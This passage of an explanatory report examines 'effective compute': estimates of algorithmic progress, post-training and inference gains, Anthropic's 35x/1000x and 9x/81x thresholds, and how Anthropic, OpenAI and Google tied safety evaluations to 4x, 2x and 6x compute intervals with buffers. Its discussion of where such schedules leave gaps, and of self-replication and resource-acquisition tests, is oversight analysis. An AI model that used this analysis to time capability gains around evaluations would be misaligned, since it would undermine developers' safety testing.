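| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Up to 2025 | Capability on 38 benchmarks | 6x |
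| Scher | 2023–2025 | Average benchmark score | 16x to 57x |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Ten easy benchmarks, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57x |

The lower figures come from older or smaller models and from pretraining alone, while the higher ones come from recent models' benchmark scores, which also reflect fine-tuning, reasoning and training on other models' output. Those gains are real, but the compute counts leave out some of the computation needed to achieve them.

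DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. This looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency if you leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

Anson Ho estimates overall progress, including post-training, at about 10x a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x. He finds this figure hard to explain. Over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, 10x a year would make the newer methods about a million times as efficient, but the two models' designs don't look that different. He thinks much of the gain comes from better training text, and much of the rest from innovations whose benefits grow with scale.

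For pretraining alone, the best-supported estimate is that better algorithms multiply effective compute by 2 to 3 each year. A much higher estimate would require large gains from training text or post-training that nobody outside the leading companies has measured well.

### Gains that grow with scale

The hardest problem in measuring algorithmic progress is that an innovation's gain may depend on how much compute the developer uses. Suppose that an innovation makes no difference at 10¹⁸ FLOP and gives a gain of 10x at 10²⁴. If the gain grows steadily on a logarithmic scale between the two, it is:

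gain = (C / 10¹⁸)^(1/6)

| Physical compute | Gain | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1x | 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.2x | 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| 10²² FLOP | 4.6x | 4.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10x | 10²⁵ FLOP |

This takes only a slightly steeper scaling law. If the reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.15 under the old method, it would fall with an exponent of 0.175 under the new one.

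A researcher who tested the innovation at 10¹⁸ FLOP would discard it as useless, while one who tested it at 10²⁰ FLOP would report a gain of 2.2x. A company that applied the 2.2x figure to a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would underestimate the run's effective compute by a factor of 4.6. Small tests can also overstate a gain. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many improvements that looked good in small tests but not in large ones.

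The yearly rate depends on scale too. Suppose a company adopts the innovation, invents nothing else and increases its physical compute 5x a year. The gain then grows by a factor of 5^(1/6) ≈ 1.31 each year. Someone comparing the company's models with the old method would report 31 per cent algorithmic progress every year, although the algorithms hadn't changed, while someone using the new method as the reference would report none.

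Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with real methods, using a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers built with the same recipe. The efficiency gain grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2x when measured against dense Transformers, which amounts to zero progress. The constant 2x is an estimate from the literature, and Tian and colleagues found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. Even so, a yearly rate means little unless the researcher names the reference method.

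If this is right, small developers have gained much less from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20x in a decade at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 32x for hardware under Moore's law. Their estimate at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 3,360x, roughly 170 times as much.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further and calls the eight-month halving time from the 2024 study mostly an artefact of its method. It argues that the field made one very valuable change, from LSTMs to Transformers, and has gained more from it each year by building larger models. That seems too strong, given how far the MIT team had to extrapolate. Anson Ho also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which gains that depend on growing compute can't explain.

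### Multiplying the two kinds of growth

To forecast effective compute, forecasters multiply the yearly growth in physical compute by the yearly gain from better methods. If physical compute grows 5x and methods give a gain of 3x:

5 × 3 = 15x a year

At that rate, effective compute grows sixfold in about eight months and about 51,000-fold in four years. Forecasters often count in orders of magnitude, which lets them add growth factors instead of multiplying them. In those units, 5x is 0.70 and 3x is 0.48, for a total of 1.18 orders of magnitude a year.

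Most of the uncertainty about how fast effective compute grows comes from the contribution of better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues use a published figure of 4.1x a year for the growth of physical compute in notable models. If physical compute grew 5x a year, Anson Ho's range of 2x to 50x for algorithms would mean that effective compute grew between 10x and 250x a year.

The benchmark scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers a rough check. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. With k = 0.168, achieving that rise through compute alone would take about 26 times as much compute each year (e^(0.55/0.168)). Dividing by the 6x for methods leaves about 4.5x for physical compute, close to the published 4.1x. The agreement is encouraging, but both results depend on the same uncertain k. With the k of the Llama 3.1 family, the yearly total would be about 98x.

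Multiplying the two growth rates also assumes that they are independent. If some of the gain from methods comes from using them at larger scales, that part will grow more slowly when physical compute does. In the illustration above, a drop in physical growth from 5x to 2x a year would cut the gain's yearly growth from 31 to 12 per cent. A forecast that kept the growth rate for methods fixed would then be too high.

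It is also easy to count the same gain twice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the yearly gain was about 4x, and his description covered better use of hardware as well as better models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example. A company buys more chips, and the share of their speed that it can use falls from 60 to 40 per cent until its engineers restore it to 60. The number of operations carried out already reflects this repair, so multiplying that number by 1.5 to credit the repair as a gain from methods would count it twice.

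### Anthropic's 35x and 1000x

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) multiplies three yearly factors for the period from about 2018 to May 2024:

- Growth in the compute used to train frontier models: 4.2x
- More efficient algorithms: 2.8x
- Better post-training: 3x
- Total: 4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35x a year

The 2.8x comes from the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Anthropic called the 3x for post-training an informal estimate and gave no reasoning for it.

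Anthropic used this 35-fold yearly growth to define a danger level called AI R&D-5, the ability to accelerate AI development dramatically. A model would reach this level if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or was projected to grow, as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Two average years would multiply effective compute by 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1000x. At this level, the policy required at least enough security to stop states from stealing the model.

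Because growth compounds, a year at twice the normal pace contains two normal years of progress and multiplies effective compute by 35 twice, or 35². Doubling the yearly factor from 35x to 70x would require a pace only about 20 per cent faster than normal. In general, if effective compute normally grows by a factor of K a year, it grows by K^s at s times the normal pace.

Squaring the yearly total also squares any error in it. The 3x factor for post-training is an informal guess, and it makes the threshold for one of Anthropic's most serious danger levels nine times higher. If the real factor were 2x, the yearly total would be about 24x and the threshold about 550x. Without post-training, the threshold would be about 140x.

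### The 9x and 81x in the newer policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the idea of a doubled pace but drops the fixed number. The equivalent threshold covers AI that can fully replace the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or a "dramatic acceleration" in progress that likely comes from automating AI research. Acceleration meets the threshold if overall capabilities improve twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as in the fastest extended period before AI contributed much to the research. That period must span at least three model generations.

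In Anthropic's example of the doubling, normal progress is 3x a year in compute and 3x in algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute grows 9x a year. Twice that pace is 9 × 9 = 81x a year. These numbers are illustrative, so Anthropic did not lower its threshold from 1000x to 81x.

In the same example, if compute still grew only 3x, methods would have to improve by 81/3 = 27x in a year to meet the test, instead of 3x. That would be three years of normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

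Anthropic adds that making researchers twice as productive doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress. Some research may have to wait for chips or experiments, and new improvements may become harder to find. The new wording fits the evidence better than a fixed 1000x did, since estimates of normal algorithmic progress differ so much. But it leaves Anthropic more room for judgement, because the company must decide what rate it would have expected without AI's help.

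### Effective compute in forecasts

Over long periods, the assumed rate of algorithmic progress can greatly change a forecast. Ajeya Cotra assumed in her 2020 model of when transformative AI might arrive that training efficiency doubled about every two and a half years. That makes a 16x gain in a decade, whereas 3x a year gives about 59,000x. Her median date was around 2050. Anson Ho, citing the writer Scott Alexander, says the low rate may have made that date more than ten years too late.

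Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* lets users set the rate of algorithmic progress. The default is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5x, with an 80 per cent interval of about 1.8x to 6x. This estimate comes from a study of computer vision, so the model includes a separate multiplier in case progress toward transformative AI is faster or slower.

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson based a model of AI "takeoff" on effective compute. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. In the model, a given amount of effective compute corresponds to a given share of tasks that AI can automate, and as AI takes over research tasks, effective compute grows faster. It is hard to judge how the forecast is doing because there is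 no agreed way to measure the share of work that AI could automate.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used simpler accounting in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each added about half an order of magnitude (about 3.2x) a year, which together make 10x a year. He extended the trend from GPT-4 to 2027 and expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with further gains from post-training and tools.

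Aschenbrenner's rate for algorithms agrees with the 2024 estimate, and his rate for compute is slightly below the 4.1x used in the MIT study. But the rise in frontier benchmark scores is equivalent to effective compute growing about 26x a year, rather than the 10x his two rates imply. Post-training, which he counted separately, probably explains part of the difference. He also attributed half of the steady growth to physical compute, which fits poorly with the past year, when models improved with little growth in training compute.

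Adding up orders of magnitude can also mislead when the gains are in different abilities. If one year's methods make models ten times as efficient at learning to code, and the next year's make them ten times as efficient at learning mathematics, the total comes to 100x, although neither gain was more than 10x. An effective compute figure avoids this only if the developer measures both gains on the same test.

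More recent forecasts focus on the "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do AI research make their successors better at it, and progress keeps accelerating. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much efficiency extra research produces. If doubling all the research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2^r, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

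Davidson and his co-author Daniel Eth point out that these estimates assume software progress of 3x a year, which may be too low. A figure like 10x would raise r and make an explosion more likely. Anson Ho agrees, but thinks existing models share a more serious flaw, because they attribute gains to research that may have come from using the same methods with more compute. Correcting for that would lower r, since automated researchers couldn't get those gains without much larger training runs.

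He now considers an explosion less likely than he did before he looked into the question. He still gives about a 15 per cent chance that automating AI research would lead to roughly five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year. Better training data might get around the limit on compute, because automated researchers could select text and build training tasks without waiting for larger runs. They could test many of those improvements with small experiments, although nobody knows how many would still help at the scale of a frontier model.

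## Gains after pretraining and at inference

Effective compute calculated from pretraining loss stops changing when pretraining ends. A developer can then fine-tune the model, connect it to a web browser, give it better prompts or let it work longer on each answer. None of this changes the pretrained model's loss, so the measured increase in effective compute stays at 1x however much the finished system improves.

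*How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had 70 to 140 times the effective pretraining compute of DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2. The estimate is the same for both models because each took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. But pretraining compute doesn't reflect that R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write long chains of reasoning before it answers, while K2 isn't.

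### Converting techniques into training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues made the first broad attempt to express such gains in units of training compute. They covered tools, prompting, fine-tuning data, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and scaffolding (software that organises a model's work into steps or divides it among several copies of the model). They estimated a technique's compute-equivalent gain by comparing a model's benchmark scores with and without it, then working out how many times more training compute would have brought the same improvement.

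Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running their own experiments. They looked for small models that used a technique and beat larger models that didn't. For example, Google trained versions of its PaLM model with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same 780 billion tokens. With chain-of-thought prompting, which puts examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, the smaller version beat the larger one without it on some maths problems. The larger version took about 9 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the technique is about 9-fold.

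| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning, as a share of training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | None to over 20 | 0.1% | 1x |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10x |
| LATS (an agent that searches through possible actions) | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | 80x |
| Verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths problems | 0.05% | 200x |
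| Minerva (fine-tuning on cleaner scientific text) | About 5 on two easier benchmarks, over 67 on two harder ones | 10% | 1x |
| InstructGPT (training to follow instructions) | None on many language tests, over 3,900 on following instructions | 0.31% | 1x |

Most of the techniques surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

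Several of these figures are probably too high. Google trained the larger PaLM on no more text than the smaller one, so the additional compute achieved less than it could have. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, going from 62 to 540 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens raises effective compute only about 5x, so a gain of 9x shrinks to about 5x. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this bias and found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting when they used data from newer models.

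The estimate of 3,900 for InstructGPT is weaker still. It multiplies a gain of 30 from imitating human demonstrations by a gain of 130 from training on human preferences. This would make the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, equivalent to a model with about 5 trillion, but the largest model in the comparison had 175 billion. The raters also judged the same quality that the training had optimised.

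A huge gain can also mean that extra training compute barely helps on a particular test. Davidson and colleagues fitted a line to PaLM's scores on a hard maths benchmark and estimated that Minerva's fine-tuning, combined with a majority vote over many answers, was worth 1.2 million times the compute. They called some of their estimates implausibly high. If no model can do a task, such as operating laboratory equipment, without a particular technique, that technique's gain has no finite value.

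Later estimates focus on reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, cites a 10x compute-equivalent gain for these models on three science and maths benchmarks. He wrote it as a fellow at MIRI, which doesn't necessarily share his views.

### Why reinforcement learning needn't lower the loss

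Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Pretraining, by contrast, makes whatever a person wrote next more likely, whether or not it was correct.

Suppose that 30 per cent of people who write about some problem use method A, that the other 70 per cent use method B, and that only A works. A well-pretrained model reproduces these proportions. At the point where the text commits to a method, its loss is 0.61, the lowest possible, and it solves the problem 30 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes it choose A 90 per cent of the time. It now solves the problem three times as often, but its loss on human text at that point is:

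−(0.3 × ln 0.9 + 0.7 × ln 0.1) ≈ 1.64

The loss has risen because the model no longer predicts the method that most people use. A developer who estimated effective compute from this loss would conclude that the model had got worse.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a shift of this kind in a real model. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 maths problems, then compared the trained model with the original on 240 questions, using 16 answers per question from each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original's 16 answers to the same question. Some of those strategies may be new, or the original may have used them too rarely to show up in 16 attempts. The experiment supports the mechanism but can't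 show how much the loss changes, because the researchers measured strategies and scores, not how well the models predicted ordinary text.

Whether the trained model is better can depend on the number of attempts. In maths especially, it usually solved more problems than the original model on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. Its compute-equivalent gain would therefore be above 1 for a single attempt and below 1 for 1,024. On BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent for one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent for 1,024.

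### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Training compute had grown about a hundredfold with each whole-number GPT generation. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the trend, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* by the news outlet Transformer. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year.

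Epoch AI explains this by the low starting point of post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. At that ratio, tripling post-training adds only 2 per cent to the total, while tripling pretraining almost triples it. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training helped at least as much. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers:

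| | Older methods | Reasoning methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | $200 million | $20 million |
| Post-training | $2 million | $2 million |
| Total | $202 million | $22 million |

Both columns are meant to give the same overall performance. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark. The estimate covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5.

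On these numbers, a measure based on pretraining loss would put GPT-5 at a tenth of the older model's effective compute, unless better pretraining methods made up the difference. Yet GPT-5 is better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. A company that started new safety tests only when this measure rose would have had no reason to test GPT-5.

Epoch AI didn't expect the saving to last. It cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to 100 per cent in eight months, and any further tripling would be expensive. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

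### Reading reinforcement-learning curves backwards

If performance rises predictably with reinforcement-learning compute, a developer might be able to convert a score into compute, as it does with loss. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) looking for such a curve. They used this formula:

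R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting value and A is its ceiling. C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted R up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

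The formula can be solved for compute. If s is the share of the possible gain that the model has achieved, (R − R₀)/(A − R₀), then:

C = C_mid × (s / (1 − s))^(1/B)

The problem arises near the ceiling, where 1 − s approaches zero. Cheng and colleagues also tested a simpler formula in which the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The two formulas were often almost indistinguishable over the range of compute used for fitting. In the illustration below, the starting score is 0.20, the ceiling is 0.60 and B is 2. The straight line touches the curve at its midpoint, a score of 0.40.

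| Score | Compute by the curve with a ceiling | Compute by the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.7x | 1.6x |
| 0.56 | 3.0x | 2.2x |
| 0.58 | 4.4x | 2.5x |
| 0.59 | 6.2x | 2.6x |
| 0.60 | No finite amount | 2.7x |

When Cheng and colleagues extended two runs to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and coding levelled off. A developer can't reliably tell from the early results which formula to use.

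The ceiling is also uncertain. Khatri and colleagues estimated its error at about 0.02 from three repeated runs. In the illustration, a score of 0.58 would correspond to 3.1x if the ceiling were 0.62, but to no finite multiple if the ceiling were 0.58.

Better methods can also raise the ceiling, which is the score a model approaches as training compute grows. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The old method could not reach 0.55 with any amount of compute, so the improvement has no compute-equivalent gain at that score. Pretraining curves also flatten, but researchers usually assume that better methods approach the same irreducible loss faster, which keeps the compute-equivalent gain finite.

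Even a reliable result would be in the wrong unit, because "3x" here means three times the reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model. The starting model matters a great deal: Khatri and colleagues found that a larger mixture-of-experts model overtook an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute the smaller model used. They left a scaling law that also covers pretraining compute and model size to future work. Cheng and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that have begun this work, by Tan and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues.

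The curves also describe performance only on problems similar to those in the training set. After the same maths training, scores for Qwen and Google's Gemma moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside maths and coding. So the inversion can compare runs that start from the same model and stay well below the ceiling, but it doesn't yet give a figure that a developer could add to effective compute from pretraining.

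### More computation per answer

A model can use extra computation on one long attempt, in which it checks its work and corrects mistakes, or on several separate attempts. Its parameters stay the same in both cases.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the effect of raising the usual limits on inference compute. They let six models from OpenAI and Anthropic submit answers repeatedly, and had the models summarise earlier work when it became too long to keep in context.

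| Benchmark | Usual limit in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

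The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the token limits were already high. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely changed even with more than 600 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely among the models.

The scoring method somewhat overstates the models' performance. On most of the benchmarks, a model got full credit if any of its submissions was correct, even when it couldn't tell which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model learned after each submission whether it was right, and 8.3 points when it didn't. A hacker can get this feedback by checking whether a program works, but a person asking for medical advice usually can't.

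AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports larger effects for cybersecurity. It uses the 80 per cent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Among models released over the past year, the horizon also grew about 60 per cent faster at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

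AISI found that the tokens needed for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, or somewhat more slowly. Allowing 20 times the tokens lengthened the horizon only sevenfold. It should have grown at least 20-fold if the token limit were the only obstacle, so the models must also have failed for other reasons.

A single long attempt takes little compute compared with training. At about two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP to process 50 million tokens, which is a millionth of a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

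### The exchange rate with training compute

Because extra computation per answer raises scores, a developer can train a smaller model and let it work longer. To estimate the exchange rate, Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP reached 70 per cent with 111,300 tokens. Models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million:

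1,600,000 / 111,300 ≈ 14.4

He gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25x. His token counts give about 1.16 orders of magnitude.

A smaller model also needs less computation per token. If both groups were compute-optimal dense models, ten times the training compute would mean about 3.2 times the parameters, so the smaller model would need 14.4/3.2 = 4.5 times the computation per answer. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b and has only 1.4 times the active parameters. With that ratio, the smaller model would need about 10 times the computation per answer.

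On this benchmark, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 5 to 10 times as much compute per answer to perform equally well. An earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson, which Ruiloba Portilla cites, was 10 to 100 times. Neither range is firm. Ruiloba Portilla's comparison mixes models from different companies and years, so some of the gap may come from better methods in the group with more training compute.

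The trade saves compute overall when a developer needs few answers. Suppose the larger of two compute-optimal models took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and uses 10,000 tokens per answer. The smaller, trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training but needs about 2 × 10¹⁶ more for each answer, so its total stays lower until it has given about 440 million answers. A popular service would soon pass that number, but someone who wants a few hundred very good answers would stay far below it.

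The philosopher Toby Ord worries that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used enough tokens on each answer. If matching each tenfold increase in training compute takes 14.4 times as many tokens, this would take about 3,000 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that this would work, because scores in his data level off and models with more training compute do better at any given number of tokens. But many of his benchmarks consist of short questions. McFadyen and colleagues report that all ten models were still improving on AISI's set of 71 cybersecurity tasks at 50 million tokens.

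### Two ways to count the missing gains

A developer could multiply effective compute by a conversion factor for each technique, as Anthropic did with its informal estimate of 3x a year for post-training. The result would still be in familiar units, and the developer could update it whenever a new technique appeared.

However, the factors depend on the task. Toolformer provides no gain on translation but a gain of more than 20-fold on factual questions. It may also be wrong to multiply the factors together. Doing so with the lower bounds for Toolformer, chain-of-thought prompting and a verifier gives 20 × 9 × 26 = 4,680. GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, would then count as 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than GPT-5 would have used if it had continued the old trend. Davidson and colleagues expect the combined gain to be well below the product, but they had too little data to say by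 how much.

The alternative is to test the finished system, with its tools, prompts and token limit, and place it on a common capability scale like the one that combines many benchmarks. This measures the combined effect of all the gains, including any overlap between them. It is the better choice for a finished system because the conversion factors are themselves derived from benchmark scores and add further errors.

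Direct testing still needs a fixed token limit, because the same model gets different scores at different limits. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a range of limits and comparing models at equal ones. The result is only a lower bound on the model's capability, because someone may find a better technique after the tests. This is one reason for a developer to test again after a set time, even if it has not trained a new model.

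The more serious drawback is that the developer loses advance warning. It can forecast pretraining loss from smaller runs and measure it during pretraining, but it can test the finished system only after pretraining and fine-tuning, when it already has a model that the tests might show to be dangerous.

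## Evaluation schedules set at 2x, 4x and 6x effective compute

A developer that tests only finished models may not learn of a dangerous ability until after it has built a model that has it. Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan to test earlier, by tying safety tests to growth in effective compute. Anthropic chose an interval of 4x, OpenAI 2x and Google 6x. All three companies later dropped these numbers from their rules on when to test.

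### The original rules

Anthropic set its evaluation interval in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which took effect on September 19. OpenAI followed on December 18 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google set its interval in May 2024.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute that calls for tests | 4x | More than 2x | 6x |
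| Time that calls for tests | 3 months | No fixed time | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Safety buffer | 6x | No figure | 6x or 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Strength of the promise | Commitment | Commitment to test "as often as needed" | Aim |

In OpenAI's framework, 2x is a minimum requirement for testing, not a fixed schedule. OpenAI planned to test continually before, during and after training, often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability. That included testing whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Staff also had to report on risk levels to an internal safety group every month.

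Anthropic applied its 4x rule during training runs as well as between models. The three-month rule covered improvements in fine-tuning and tools, which the measure of pretraining progress largely misses. For models more dangerous than those of 2023, Anthropic thought it might need to test at every 2x increase in effective compute or use a larger buffer.

Testers looked for signs that a model needed stricter safeguards. Anthropic sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and placed its best model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. A model belonged at level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks involving copying itself and acquiring resources. It also belonged there if it could do either after further work costing less than 1 per cent of its training cost. Testers therefore had to fine-tune the model and give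 it tools, as someone who stole it might, rather than just question it as it was.

### The safety buffer

Any schedule leaves a gap in which a model can become dangerous before the next test. Anthropic pointed out that developers train models in discrete sizes, and that serious tests can take a long time. It therefore designed its tests to give a warning below the level it considered dangerous. It aimed for a 6x safety buffer between the warning and that level, and made this larger than the 4x interval so that training could continue during the tests.

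Google used the term Critical Capability Level for the point at which a model may pose heightened risk without safeguards. For its "early warning evaluations", in which a pass is the warning sign, Google planned to use tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of such a level.

A buffer protects least when a model falls just short of the warning level in one round of tests. Suppose the warning level is at an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP and the dangerous level is at 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

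| | Anthropic's rule | Google's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Last test without a warning | Just under 10²⁶ | Just under 10²⁶ |
| Next test | Just under 4 × 10²⁶ | Just under 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Dangerous level | 6 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Growth left after the next test | 1.5x | Almost none |

If effective compute grows 9x a year, the remaining 1.5x gives Anthropic about two months to finish its tests and act. Under Google's rule, the model would be about to reach the dangerous level when the warning came. Google would have had some margin if models passed the warning tests well before the 6x point, but it didn't say how much margin it wanted.

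Fine-tuning could also use up some of the buffer. At Anthropic's later informal estimate of 3x a year, post-training adds about 1.3x in three months. A model that had nearly reached both of Anthropic's triggers might therefore have gained about 4 × 1.3 ≈ 5.3x since its last test, still less than the 6x buffer. The same calculation under Google's rule gives about 7.9x, more than the buffer.

OpenAI relied on forecasts instead of a numerical buffer. Its restrictions applied both when a model reached a given level of risk and when the company predicted that it would. In one hypothetical example from OpenAI, staff discover a much better way of prompting a model. They project that cybersecurity risk will become "critical", the highest level, within six months, when a new model finishes training. OpenAI would then have to add safeguards before continuing the run. A forecast can account for a new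 prompting technique, which a measure based on loss can't, but it only helps if it is accurate.

The companies also planned different responses to a warning. Anthropic would pause training unless it already had the security needed for the next level. If a model had passed the dangerous level unnoticed, the company would lock down access to the model's parameters, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them. Google would pause further development or deployment, or use other measures such as more precise tests. Such tests are a milder response because they might show that the warning had come too early and that training could continue.

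### Why the companies chose this unit

None of the three companies explained how it arrived at its number, though they said a little more about why they used effective compute.

Anthropic wanted to evaluate models at regular intervals to limit how far one could overshoot a dangerous level. It used "scaling" to mean any broad increase in capability, whether from more compute or better algorithms, so it needed a measure that included both. Google likewise included algorithmic progress in its definition. OpenAI said only that it aimed to catch every non-trivial change in capability.

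The other advantages are inferences from how the measure works. A developer can estimate effective compute from the loss during pretraining, when there is still time to stop. The number of parameters can't be used this way because it stays the same throughout training. Raw FLOP can be counted during training, but the count doesn't reflect improvements in training methods. For example, one of the abilities that OpenAI's framework rated as critical was finding and confirming a twofold improvement in compute efficiency without human help. If a model did this and OpenAI adopted the improvement, the next model could reach 2x effective compute with no more operations than the last, and a rule based on FLOP wouldn't trigger a test.

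OpenAI's reason for listing a major algorithmic breakthrough separately is less obvious, since effective compute already includes algorithmic progress. Perhaps the company wanted to test as soon as it discovered a breakthrough, before training a model whose loss would show the benefit. Some breakthroughs also come after pretraining and don't lower the loss.

Unlike a fixed calendar, a schedule based on effective compute adjusts to the speed of progress. If effective compute grows 9x a year, a company that tests every six months lets it grow 3x between tests. If the exponential growth rate doubles, to 81x a year, the same six-month schedule lets it grow 9x. A rule that requires a test after every 4x increase would bring the next test forward.

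Google worried about this kind of acceleration, and one of its Critical Capability Levels covered a model that could speed up algorithmic progress at a leading laboratory, for example by a factor of three. On Anthropic's illustrative figures, a threefold speed-up alone would raise the growth of effective compute from 9x to 81x a year. Google would then have reached each 6x step in half the usual time, without needing to revise its schedule.

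But a buffer measured in effective compute lasts less time when effective compute grows faster. At 81x a year, the 1.5x that Anthropic had left in the worst case lasts about a month instead of two. Staff can't necessarily build safeguards twice as fast just because models are improving twice as fast. OpenAI noted that stronger security, for example, takes time to put in place.

### How often the tests would come

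Under the square rule, the square root of each interval gives the matching increase in model size. The times below use the 9x and 81x figures from Anthropic's illustration of normal and doubled progress.

| Interval | Growth in parameters | Tests per 100x growth in effective compute | Months between tests at 9x a year | Months between tests at 81x a year |
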